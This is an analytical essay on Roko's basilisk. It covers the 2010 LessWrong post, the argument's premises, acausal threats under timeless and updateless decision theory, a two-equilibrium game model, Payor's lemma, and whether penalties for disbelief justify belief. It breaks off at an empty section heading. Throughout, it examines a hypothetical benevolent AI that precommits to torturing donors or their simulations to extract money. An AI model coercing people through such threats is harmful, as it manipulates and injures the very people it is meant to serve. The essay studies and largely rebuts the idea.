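# Self-referential threats: can an argument that threatens those who dismiss it be rationally resisted?

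## What is Roko's basilisk?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might come to exist and did not do enough to bring it about. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and the future of AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. According to Roko's argument, learning of the danger exposes a person to it. The name comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, by way of David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which certain images kill whoever looks at them.

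The basilisk is the best-known example of a self-referential threat, which is a threat to penalise people for failing to act on the argument that contains it. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject, which helped make the basilisk famous. The anthropologist Beth Singler discusses its similarity to Pascal's wager in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). Most people find the argument silly when they first hear it. Epistemology, game theory and decision theory all bear on whether that reaction can be well defended.

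### What Roko wrote

Many of Roko's readers expected a "singularity", a point at which AI would far surpass human intelligence, and thought that it might leave a single system (a "singleton") in control of the future. They called a singularity that went well for humanity "positive". To bring one about, Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly the values people would share if they knew more and reasoned better. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took donations to work towards such an AI and so reduce existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

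The post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It followed a post from the previous day about the strain that giving to this cause put on donors and the people close to them. In the best-known passage of the new post, Roko suggested that even if things went well, the AI in charge might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a course of action. Donors who expected the punishment would give more, making a positive singularity more likely. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical article that preserves much of the passage, explains the motive. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent AI could save many of them, so a utilitarian AI, which adds up harms and benefits, would count each day of delay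 as a great loss.

Roko's threat was aimed at people who were already helping to reduce existential risk, perhaps "the least generous half" of them, though most retellings leave this out. People who ignored existential risk had nothing to fear, and Roko imagined a world of "fun and plenty" for them. He also noticed that a donor might give more to escape punishment, but that thinking this way would give an AI more reason to threaten them. Roko granted that this would be unjust, and called it an "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice.

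### The argument in steps

Roko did not number his premises. Set out in order, the argument needs at least these:

1. A superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated values may well come to exist.
2. By those values, the sooner and the more surely it exists, the better, because it will prevent deaths and disasters.
3. Some people who live before it could help to bring it about, and know that they could.
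4. Some of these people would help more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
5. They can work out, well enough, whether the AI would punish them, so its policy can influence them before it exists.
6. The AI will count this influence as a reason for having the policy, and will carry the policy out.
7. The AI will be able to reach the people concerned, and will judge that the good done by its earlier arrival outweighs their suffering.

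If all of this holds, the AI will punish people who knew and held back.

The seventh premise has a problem, because many of those people may be dead by then. RationalWiki's article says the AI would solve this by building a simulation of the dead person and punishing that. Many LessWrong users thought that an accurate copy of a person's mind would be that person. Someone who does not care what happens to a copy has much less to fear, so the AI has less to gain by threatening them.

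The fifth and sixth premises are the strangest because, unlike an ordinary blackmailer, this one does not exist yet and cannot send a threat. Roko thought the threat might still work, for reasons he drew from a dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

### Choices that someone else can predict

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a player faces her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

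Causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among academic decision theorists, is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best outcome. A player who follows it will defect against her twin. Nothing she does can affect the other room, and defecting earns her $1,000 more in either case: $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if her twin defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both leave with $1,000.

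Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already inside. If the predictor is as reliable as her record, people who take both average $11,000 and people who take one average $990,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice itself, however the player arrives at it, and that anyone can make that choice.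 Problems in which someone else's behaviour depends on a copy or a prediction of the agent's decision are called "Newcomblike".

Logical decision theories are the main rivals to CDT here. An agent who follows one chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. The twins are like the calculators, so the player assumes that both will cooperate or both will defect, and she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her plays the same role as the twin, and she takes one box. Correlation alone does not have this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The lesion contains no model of the smoker's choice, so an agent of this kind who would enjoy smoking smokes.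 Roko could draw on two of these theories, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent selects a whole policy instead of a single act. Functional decision theory (FDT) came later.

### Alice and Bob

A simplified case shows how these theories seem to give a future agent power over a present one. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will start running years from now. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that he will exist. Bob wants her to leave him some money.

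Suppose that giving the gift would lower Alice's well-being by 10 units and raise Bob's by 50. Suppose also that Bob could later do something to Alice that would lower her well-being by 100 units and his own by 1.

| Bob's program | Alice leaves the money | Alice keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes her if she left nothing | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
| Never punishes | Alice −10, Bob +50 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

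If Alice reads the code and finds the first program, she does better to leave the money, but if she finds the second, she does better to keep it. Bob therefore gains 50 if he is the sort who punishes and nothing if he isn't, and when he gains, he never has to punish anyone.

But suppose Bob starts to run and finds that there is no money. Alice has already made her choice, so punishing her would leave him 1 worse off and bring him nothing. If Bob follows CDT, he leaves her alone, and Alice could have seen in his code that she was safe. If he follows TDT or UDT, he may reason differently. To the extent that Alice predicted him correctly, she was in effect running a copy of him in her head, so his decision and her prediction are related like the answers of the two calculators. He can then treat her gift as depending on his readiness to punish, which gives him a reason to be ready. It seems,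 then, that Alice has to pay a blackmailer who does not exist yet.

This is an acausal threat, which is meant to work through the hearer's reasoning about the threatener, with no causal contact between them. In Roko's application, the donor is Alice and the AI is Bob. Roko thought that the AI would single out people who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of simulating its reasoning. The example favors his argument, though, because Alice has Bob's exact code and is certain that he will exist. No donor has that code or that certainty, and Yudkowsky has denied that anyone on Earth knows enough to be in her position. The example also assumes that Alice will look at Bob's program and pick the outcome that is better for her, although she too might have a policy.

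### A reason not to build it

Roko offered all this as a reason not to build such an AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would make people storm the Singularity Institute instead of donating to it, Roko agreed and wrote, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the designers to replace CEV with something that could not punish people working to reduce existential risk.

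In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) attributes the usual misreading of Roko's argument to a logical error. Roko claimed that if we build this kind of AI, it will punish people who do not give enough. One can accept that claim and conclude that we should not build the AI, but many journalists reported it as an argument for giving the AI money. Bensinger found no example of anyone using the argument to raise funds, and he notes that other LessWrong users rejected it as a reason either to support or to oppose AI safety work.

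He is right about Roko's conclusion, but besides criticizing CEV, the post offered frightened donors a cheap way to protect themselves. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality, so Roko thought that a donor who firmly resolved to give away any winnings would have met the AI's demand. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

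### How the story changed

In the popular version, which most people find silly, the AI punishes everyone who has heard of it and does not help. The change from Roko's version is easy to miss. IFLScience's 2025 article *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his sentence about potential donors, then extends the danger to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to do what they could. Roko addressed a small circle, and his demand was much more exact: all of their disposable income.

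Other retellings leave out the AI's benevolence. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes an all-powerful AI that might punish us for eternity if we do not help bring it into existence. Benevolence mattered a great deal to Roko because it gave the AI its motive (arriving earlier would save lives) and made the conclusion disturbing for people who hoped to build a benevolent AI. But the mechanism of the threat does not depend on benevolence, since any future agent that wanted something from people in the past could try the same thing. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, treats the basilisk as one case of "acausal extortion". The post reports an apparent consensus on the site that such extortion does not work on humans, but finds the usual reasons inconclusive.

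### Threats and warnings

The word "threat" needs a definition because much of the debate depends on how much worse off the AI would be if it carried out the punishment. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a speaker who says he will do X unless the hearer does Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and a threat if X would be worse for both. A seller who says he will accept another buyer's equally good offer unless you pay by Friday is giving a warning. In Parfit's example of a threat, two people are on a desert island, and one has a bomb and says he will blow up the island, himself included, unless the other works for him.

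By this definition, Roko's AI makes a threat, or would if it could speak to us. Punishment uses up resources, and an AI that cares about human welfare also loses something, by its own standards, whenever a human suffers. An AI without that benevolence may be giving a warning instead. If it enjoyed cruelty, for example, it would lose nothing by punishing people, so there would be no puzzle about why it would carry out the punishment.

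A hearer complies by doing what the threat demands, which here means giving everything to the AI's creation. A hearer dismisses the argument by giving it no weight in deciding what to do. A hearer might also do neither, and instead take the argument seriously but refuse to comply, or campaign for a different kind of AI, as Roko did.

Whether a hearer can rationally resist depends on several questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

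- **Belief:** is there any reason to think that an AI with this policy will exist, and not one with some other policy or none?
- **Stakes:** if the probability is tiny but the penalty enormous, how much should the penalty count?
- **Credibility:** would the AI have a reason to carry out the punishment once people had defied it?
- **Policy:** can it be rational to refuse threats as a rule, even in a case where refusing turns out worse for the one who refuses?

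## In what sense does the threat refer to itself?

People who call Roko's basilisk self-referential may mean any of three things. The first is that hearing the argument makes a person a possible target of the AI. The second is that the AI punishes people for rejecting the argument. The third is that the threat is worth making only if people who hear the argument act on it.

Each loop also occurs outside the basilisk. Some theologians hold that God will not condemn people who never heard his commands, in which case a missionary endangers his listeners just by speaking to them (exposure). The writer of a chain letter promises bad luck to anyone who throws it away (defiance). Kidnapping for ransom pays only if families give in (incentive), though people can be kidnapped without ever having heard of kidnapping.

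### Which loops are Roko's

The incentive loop is there in full, since Roko's AI has its policy only because donors who expect punishment will give more.

The exposure loop is weaker in his text than most people remember. His AI would punish people who knew about existential risks, and his readers already knew about them, so they were liable before they opened the post. Reading it could only make things worse, by leading them to weigh the threat. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him telling readers who ignored his warning that "you deserve what you get". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some readers complained in the comments that he had put them in greater danger. Yudkowsky set a much stricter condition. In his angry reply, which LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, a superintelligence has a motive to blackmail people only if they think about it "in sufficient detail".

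The exposure loop depends on the incentive loop, because the threat must work best on people who have considered the argument for Roko's AI to single them out. If hearing the argument never changed what anyone did, the AI would have no reason to distinguish people who had heard it from people who hadn't.

The defiance loop comes from retellings of Roko's argument. In his version, the AI punishes people for keeping their money, whatever they think of his reasoning. A donor who found the argument ridiculous would still be safe if she gave away all her disposable income, while a believer who gave only half would be punished. In the popular version, the offence is to hear the argument, find it silly and do nothing.

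### Liars, truth-tellers and Curry's paradox

So much self-reference can make the argument look like a logical paradox, the best-known of which is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If that sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so it cannot consistently be either.

The exposure and defiance loops don't create this problem. Suppose a woman hears the argument and rejects it. If the AI never exists, she was right and nothing happens to her. If it does exist and has the policy, she was wrong and it punishes her. Both cases are consistent, and her rejecting the argument doesn't make it true.

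With the incentive loop, what hearers believe does affect whether they are right. Even so, the closest comparison is the sentence "This sentence is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller. We can suppose without contradiction that it is true or that it is false, but nothing in the sentence settles which is correct.

Curry's paradox seems to prove a conclusion without any premises. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the AI will punish you." Suppose it is true. Then its "if" part holds, so the AI will punish you. This shows that if the sentence is true, the AI will punish you. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and the AI will punish you. The same steps would prove any other claim, so logicians look for a fault in the rules for "true" or for "if". Roko's argument contains no such sentence. It needs premises about what an AI would want and how donors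 would behave, and anyone can deny those without revising logic.

### A model with two stable outcomes

A small model shows how the incentive loop works. A threatener faces a large group of hearers and decides whether to adopt a policy of punishing everyone who refuses to comply. With the policy, it gains 10 from each hearer who complies and loses 2 for each one it punishes. Without the policy, it neither gains nor loses anything. A hearer who complies loses 5. A hearer who refuses loses 100 if the threatener has the policy and nothing if it does not.

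The model rests on two assumptions that favour the threatener. One is that the threatener can commit itself in advance to the punishment, which leaves aside whether a real threatener would carry it out. The other is that none of the hearers who comply would have done so without the policy.

If a share *p* of the hearers comply, the threatener's average gain per hearer is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 2. The policy therefore pays only if more than one sixth of them comply. With 120 hearers, the figures are:

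| Hearers who comply | Gain from compliance | Cost of punishment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 | −240 |
| 10 | 100 | 220 | −120 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 600 | 120 | +480 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | +1,200 |

A hearer who assigns the policy probability *q* expects to lose 100*q* if she refuses and 5 if she complies. Complying is better only if *q* is more than 5%.

An outcome is stable if nobody would do better by changing their own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. One stable outcome is that the threatener has the policy and everyone complies. A hearer who stopped complying would lose 100 instead of 5, and a threatener that dropped the policy would lose 10 per hearer. Another is that there is no policy and nobody complies. A hearer who started complying would lose 5 for nothing, and a threatener that adopted the policy would lose 2 per hearer for nothing. There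 is also a balancing point, where exactly one sixth of hearers comply and they think the policy is exactly 5% likely, but a small change in either direction moves the group towards one of the stable outcomes.

The question "Is there such a threat?" therefore has two consistent answers. If hearers expect the threat, they comply, which makes it worth making, but if they don't expect it, they refuse, and it isn't worth making. Beliefs about a bank can be self-fulfilling in a similar way. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, which can bring down a sound bank, but when they trust it, they leave their money in and it survives. In the basilisk's case, compliance would also help to create the threatener.

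### What could select between them

The threatener wants everyone to comply, while every hearer would prefer that nobody did. If the hearers could choose together, they would all refuse. They may need to act together, since anyone who refuses alone gets punished. The threatener benefits from the policy unless at least five sixths of the hearers refuse.

It also matters who commits first. If the threatener commits and the hearers can see that it has, each of them will give up 5 to avoid losing 100. If the hearers can visibly bind themselves to refuse before the threatener chooses, it has nothing to gain by threatening them. Donors act before the AI exists, which ought to put them in the stronger position. Roko removes this advantage by assuming that donors can foresee the AI's policy and will adjust to it.

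Starting beliefs could also settle the matter. A hearer who had no idea what to expect, and so gave the policy a probability of one half, would comply, because she would expect to lose 50 by refusing. A threatener that expected half the hearers to comply would adopt the policy, for an average gain of 4 per hearer. Game theorists call such an outcome "risk-dominant", which roughly means that it is the safer bet for players who are very unsure of each other. This counts against people who dismiss the threat. But one half is a strange starting point for such a specific claim about a machine that does not exist. A hearer who starts below 5% will refuse, and if enough others do the same, they will be right to doubt that the threatener will adopt the policy.

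People who cannot communicate often settle on the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The basilisk stands out among imaginable threats because it is famous. But I think doing nothing stands out more to people who are already doing nothing, and it does not require anyone to work out what the AI wants.

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He granted that nobody had yet proved this formally. In the model, ignoring the threat is stable, but so is giving in, so calling the first equilibrium "obvious" requires one of these reasons for expecting refusal.

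Two changes to the model weaken the threat. The first is to let the AI choose whom it threatens. A 2014 Slate article, quoted in LessWrong's article, told readers that "The problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you", because the AI would blackmail the people on whom blackmail works. If the AI can tell hearers apart, the one-sixth rule applies to each of them separately, so the AI gains by threatening a particular woman only if the chance that she will comply is more than one in six. Her safety then no longer depends on what other hearers do.

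The other change is to count only the compliance that the policy causes. If hearers cannot tell whether the threatener has committed itself, those who expect the policy will comply whether it exists or not. Adopting it then produces no extra compliance, and the threatener loses 2 for every refuser, so even one refuser in a million makes bluffing the better choice. The threatener benefits from committing only if hearers can tell a committed threatener from a bluffer.

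### Payor's lemma

In the model, "yes" is only one of two consistent answers. Some self-referential reasoning goes further and proves that the answer is "yes". Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, uses a result of this kind to show how a group can reach a self-validating agreement. He credits the result to James Payor.

Write □x for "x is provable". According to Payor's lemma, if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group proves it will cooperate, it really will. He calls this trustworthiness, and it is not trivial, because a group can misunderstand itself. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six steps:

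1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because "if we prove that we will cooperate, we will" is true of any group that cooperates anyway.
2. So if the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. By assumption, if the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if the group provably cooperates, it cooperates. In other words, it is trustworthy.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof that the group is trustworthy, so it is provably trustworthy.
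6. By step 3, it cooperates.

Löb's theorem, an older result, states that if □x → x is provable, then so is x. Its usual proof relies on the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then x", which closely resembles the one in Curry's paradox but is harmless because it concerns proof instead of truth. Payor's lemma can be proved without such a sentence. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch estimates that using the lemma shortens the proof of group cooperation from about 18 lines of logic to about 6.

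The conclusion depends on step 3, which is an assumption about the agents. Critch's theorem concerns agents that check whether the group is trustworthy in this sense and cooperate if it is. Steps 1 and 2 still hold for agents without that disposition, but they don't imply anything about what those agents will do.

To apply the lemma to the basilisk, let x be "the AI makes the threat and the hearers comply". The lemma then requires a proof that the AI and the hearers will all play their parts if they can prove that a proof of x would lead them to do so. If even one hearer would keep her money after seeing such a proof, no sound system can prove that premise. The lemma would work just as well for hearers disposed to refuse, with x as "the hearers refuse and the AI makes no threat". Critch applies this kind of reasoning to norms that most agents would welcome.

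Abram Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), describes how agents can use Löb's theorem to secure a good outcome by arranging things so that believing in the outcome makes it real. A reader replied that the same disposition towards a bad outcome is "harmful fatalism", and suggested that an agent might instead be disposed to prevent a bad outcome x if x were provable. Nobody could then prove x in a consistent system, although the reader noted that x might still happen.

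Real hearers also work with probabilities, not proofs. Demski finds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile under uncertainty, and he expects Payor's lemma to adapt better. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) gives a probabilistic version of the lemma but leaves open whether its assumptions are reasonable.

### Does "yes" validate itself?

A LessWrong post from April 2026 uses the incentive loop to argue that the basilisk may be a real danger. According to the post, humans and a future AI can both ask whether the AI would benefit from torturing people who did not help to create it, and each must imagine how the other will answer. A "yes" answer validates itself. The post concedes that "no" might too, but favours "yes" because many people remain deeply disturbed by the basilisk despite the counterarguments, and some of them seem likely to act on it.

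The model supports the concession, but it gives less support to the reason for favouring "yes", because the threatener gains from compliance, not from fear. RationalWiki's article reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community in which 8.8% of about 1,600 respondents said they had felt anxiety about the basilisk. Another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents chose to take part, and the question did not cover whether they had given money or changed their work.

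The figure of one sixth depends on the numbers in the model, as a defender of the post could point out. The share needed is the AI's loss from punishing one hearer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from one who complies. If compliance were worth 1,000 to the AI and punishment still lost it 2, about one hearer in 500 would be enough. But some hearers may react by working against the AI, as Roko wanted its designers to do when he asked them to change its goals. If each opponent harms the AI's prospects as much as a complier helps them, then with stakes this large the loss from punishment hardly matters, and the threat benefits the AI only if it wins more helpers than opponents, which can't be determined from the number of people it frightens.

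The post also compares the hearers' position to a prisoner's dilemma in which complying is defecting. But a hearer in the model has no temptation to defect when the others cooperate. If the others refuse, and the threat is therefore not worth making, complying would only leave her 5 worse off. To refuse, she needs only enough confidence that the others will too, and most people who hear the argument do nothing about it.

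## Does a penalty for disbelief give a reason to believe?

In the popular version of the basilisk, a hearer who dismisses the argument is in danger. This can sound like a reason to believe the argument, in case it is true.

Logicians call such an appeal an *argumentum ad baculum*, Latin for "argument to the stick", and usually class it as a fallacy. A threat alone is not a fallacy, because it is not an argument. A robber who says "Your money or your life" isn't trying to prove anything. Reasoning from a threat to a decision can also be sound. Suppose campaigners tell a tenant that they will evict him unless he joins their demonstration against the expansion of a park. If they have the power to do it, he may be right to conclude that he should join. But he would be wrong to conclude from the threat that the expansion is a bad idea, because they would evict him for refusing whether it was or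 not.

A penalty gives a hearer more to lose by disagreeing, but it normally doesn't change the chance that the claim is true. A hearer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has its policy should not move to 10% just because someone retells the story with a punishment ten times as bad. The incentive loop allows one exception. A harsher penalty might frighten more people into complying, which would give the AI more to gain from having the policy. But this exception rests on claims about how people respond to fear and what the AI would gain from their compliance, and a hearer would have to argue for both.

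### When a threat is evidence

A hearer does learn something about the speaker from a spoken threat. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller imagines that one slice of pizza is left after a department party. Biggs is standing over the box, and Wedge says from across the room that she will punch him if he takes the slice. Biggs now has some reason to expect a punch if he does. How strong that reason is depends on what he knows about Wedge, such as whether she enjoys violence or wants a reputation for keeping her word.

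Suppose Luke, a bystander, tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him. As Schiller points out, Biggs gets the same information, but Luke has not threatened him, because Luke has no control over what Wedge does. Biggs should want to know how Luke found out.

Roko is in Luke's position. If a machine announced the policy, that would at least show that it existed and wanted something, and people could then find out what it could do. No machine has announced anything. Roko's evidence was his own argument, which his readers could examine, so his posting it gave them little further reason to expect punishment.

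### The demon and the saucer of mud

If the benefit of believing a claim is a reason to believe it at all, it is a very different kind of reason from evidence that the claim is true. Philosophers have studied this difference most closely in a debate about value.

*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) discusses an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which an evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, yet the threat makes it no better. This is awkward for a long-standing theory that a thing is valuable if there are reasons to favour it, because the theory implies that the demon could make mud valuable by threatening people. Defenders of the theory answer that the demon supplies the wrong kind of reason, but it is difficult to explain what makes it the wrong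 kind.

Parfit distinguished "object-given" reasons, which come from facts about the thing one wants, from "state-given" reasons, which come from facts about the state of wanting it. The demon's threat seems to give a state-given reason, because it concerns what will happen to you if you lack the preference. But suppose the demon demands that you admire him instead of the mud. His readiness to punish you is then a fact about the object of your admiration, but it does not make him admirable.

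Parfit also thought that a state-given reason for a desire is a reason to want to have the desire and to try to acquire it. He wrote that if he knew he would be tortured tomorrow, it might be better for him to want to be tortured, because he would look forward to it happily, but the desire would be irrational. On this view, a penalty for disbelief could give a hearer a reason to make herself believe, but no reason to believe. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are unconvinced. They see no ground for denying that the demon's victims have a reason to have the preference, since he spares people who have it whether or not they tried to acquire it.

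Their own test is that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person has the attitude *for*. A woman's courage, for example, justifies our admiration and is also what we admire her for. A reason for belief meets the second condition by serving as a premise. Someone who sees that the cat has come in soaking wet can infer that it is raining. But you cannot infer that a problem has a solution from the fact that believing so would make your life more bearable. Most penalties for disbelief fail the test in the same way. If an inquisitor will burn you for denying that the sun goes round the earth, you cannot infer from this that it does.

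The philosopher Folke Tersman found a self-referential threat that passes the test. His demon demands admiration for his determination to punish anyone who does not admire him for it. That determination both gives you a reason to admire him and is what you must admire him for. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that the reason is still of the wrong kind, because the determination makes the demon worse.

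In a similar case about belief, based on the basilisk, the AI will punish people for not believing that it will exist. If the AI will punish me for my disbelief, it follows that the AI will exist, so here, unusually, the claim about the penalty could serve as a premise. But a hearer has no grounds for accepting this premise unless she already has grounds for expecting the AI to exist. She has been given only a description of a penalty, which anyone could make up.

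### The case for useful beliefs

Pragmatists about belief think that the benefits of a belief can be a genuine reason to hold it. William James defended a right to believe beyond the evidence in some cases where it cannot settle a question and we must choose. Leary, in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, counts him among the "pluralists", who accept both practical and truth-related reasons for belief. Robust pragmatists accept only practical reasons, and "alethists" accept only truth-related ones.

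In one of Leary's examples, a demon will torture you and your loved ones if you believe that *Game of Thrones* was filmed in Dubrovnik. You have just toured the city and seen the locations. Leary and other pluralists think that, all things considered, you ought not to believe it. If a belief would do no harm except spoil the ending of the series for you, they think you ought to believe what the evidence supports.

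In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) defends the simpler view that beliefs are rational for the same kinds of reasons as actions such as listening to a CD or mowing the lawn. She compares always following the evidence to always singing in key. Each is usually a good habit, and following the evidence helps us form the true beliefs we need to find the lecture room or plan for retirement. But if a tyrant threatens to torture a singer unless he sings out of key, singing in key would be irrational, and Rinard thinks following the evidence can be irrational in the same way. She also describes a seriously ill patient who is more likely to survive if she believes she will recover. It is hard to tell this patient that she should believe only what her doctors' figures support.

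Philosophers who accept both practical and epistemic reasons for belief have to say how the two combine. Andrew Reisner proposed that only the evidence counts until the practical reasons reach a certain strength, and that beyond this threshold only the practical reasons count. Bradley (2023), in *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, gives the example of someone who has evidence against God's existence. She might be required to believe anyway if the threat is hell, but perhaps not if it is Siberia. Bradley finds the sudden switch implausible. He thinks turning an atheist into a believer should take a stronger practical reason than turning an agnostic into one, and a stronger one still if the person has weighty evidence for her present view.

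In *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, Berker (2018) concludes from problems of this sort that there are no practical reasons for belief. His main objection, as Bradley reports it, is that ties between practical reasons work differently from ties in evidence. If you have equally good practical reasons to go out and to stay in, you may do either, but if the evidence for and against a claim is equally good, you should suspend judgment rather than pick a side. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the ill patient has no reason to be hopeful.

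Even if the pragmatists are right, their view does little to support the basilisk. In their examples the demon and the tyrant exist, and the victims know it. A hearer of Roko's argument is still trying to find out whether there is any penalty, so her practical reason to believe is only as strong as the chance that the penalty exists. She must also weigh the drawbacks of believing, which include worry and perhaps the loss of a great deal of money. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would have a motive to blackmail only people who think about it in enough detail, believing could put her in more danger by leading her to study the argument, and her practical reasons might then favour disbelief.

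### Believing on demand

Someone with an excellent reason to believe something may still be unable to believe it. Rinard admits that she would probably fail if she tried very hard to believe that pigs fly. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this failure was inevitable, because nobody could regard something as her own belief, and so as true, while knowing that she had acquired it at will. Rinard thinks the obstacle is a contingent fact about human psychology. She imagines a machine with a button that instantly produces belief in an afterlife, and sees no reason why someone could not press it.

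Without a machine, people have to use slower methods to make themselves believe. In *Pensées*, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argues that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. His imagined listener accepts the argument but protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to behave like a believer, as others in his position have done, by taking holy water and having masses said. He promises that this "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness." The listener answers that this is just what he is afraid of.

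His fear is reasonable. Pascal says that the method works by calming the passions, not by adding proofs, so it might work equally well for a false religion. If it succeeds, the convert will have a new belief and the same evidence as before.

Intentions are hard to form on command, much as beliefs are. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow.

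This looks like easy money until you try to earn it:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to that.
2. You will then have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it.
3. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it.
4. If you expect to change your mind as soon as the money is safe, you do not now intend to drink.

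The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that a rational person could form the intention and then drink. His view depends on whether it is rational to act on a disposition because it was useful to have.

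An AI that demanded belief would face the same difficulty. Many of its victims could not make themselves believe, however frightened they were, and it would gain nothing by threatening those people.

### Act or be punished

Suppose the billionaire instead pays you for drinking the toxin. The puzzle disappears because you now have a reason to drink, and most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. You can easily form the intention.

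Roko's AI makes this second kind of offer, because it wants donations and a sceptic's money is as useful to it as a believer's. Pascal advised his listener to act like a believer, for instance by taking holy water, in the hope that belief would follow. Someone threatened by the basilisk can escape the punishment just by donating, whether or not belief follows.

Leary gives a matching example about action. You are about to run an experiment that would establish facts of no practical importance to anyone, and a demon threatens to torture you and your loved ones unless you sabotage it. Leary thinks you should sabotage it. An alethist can agree, because he objects only to practical reasons for *belief*. He would still deny that a threat of torture gives you any reason to change your mind about Dubrovnik.

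A hearer also does not have to believe the threat is real for it to affect what she should do. People insure their houses against fire without believing the houses will burn down. In the model from the previous section, a hearer loses 5 by complying, and she loses 100 by refusing if the policy exists. If she is 90% sure that the policy does not exist, her expected loss from refusing is still 10, so complying is the better choice. If the penalty were 10,000, her expected loss from refusing would be 10 even if she were 99.9% sure that the policy did not exist.

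This reasoning does not appeal to force. The hearer based her probability on the evidence, and the size of the penalty affected only what she stood to lose. The rule against treating penalties as evidence still helps someone if the AI seems more likely the longer she imagines the punishment, because her fear is not evidence that the AI will exist. But the rule only stops her from raising the probability. To justify keeping her money, she needs grounds for a much lower probability, or a reason why such a small chance should not decide what she does.

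## Why does such an argument seem silly, and may one dismiss it without refuting it?

The popular version of the basilisk immediately strikes many people as silly, and they take that as grounds for giving it a very low probability. The feeling is not an argument, but at least three arguments may lie behind it. One is that anybody could use the same trick to demand anything. Another is that frightening stories spread whether or not they are true. A third is that a story is suspect when its believers have an answer ready for everyone who rejects it.

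### The same penalty for any demand

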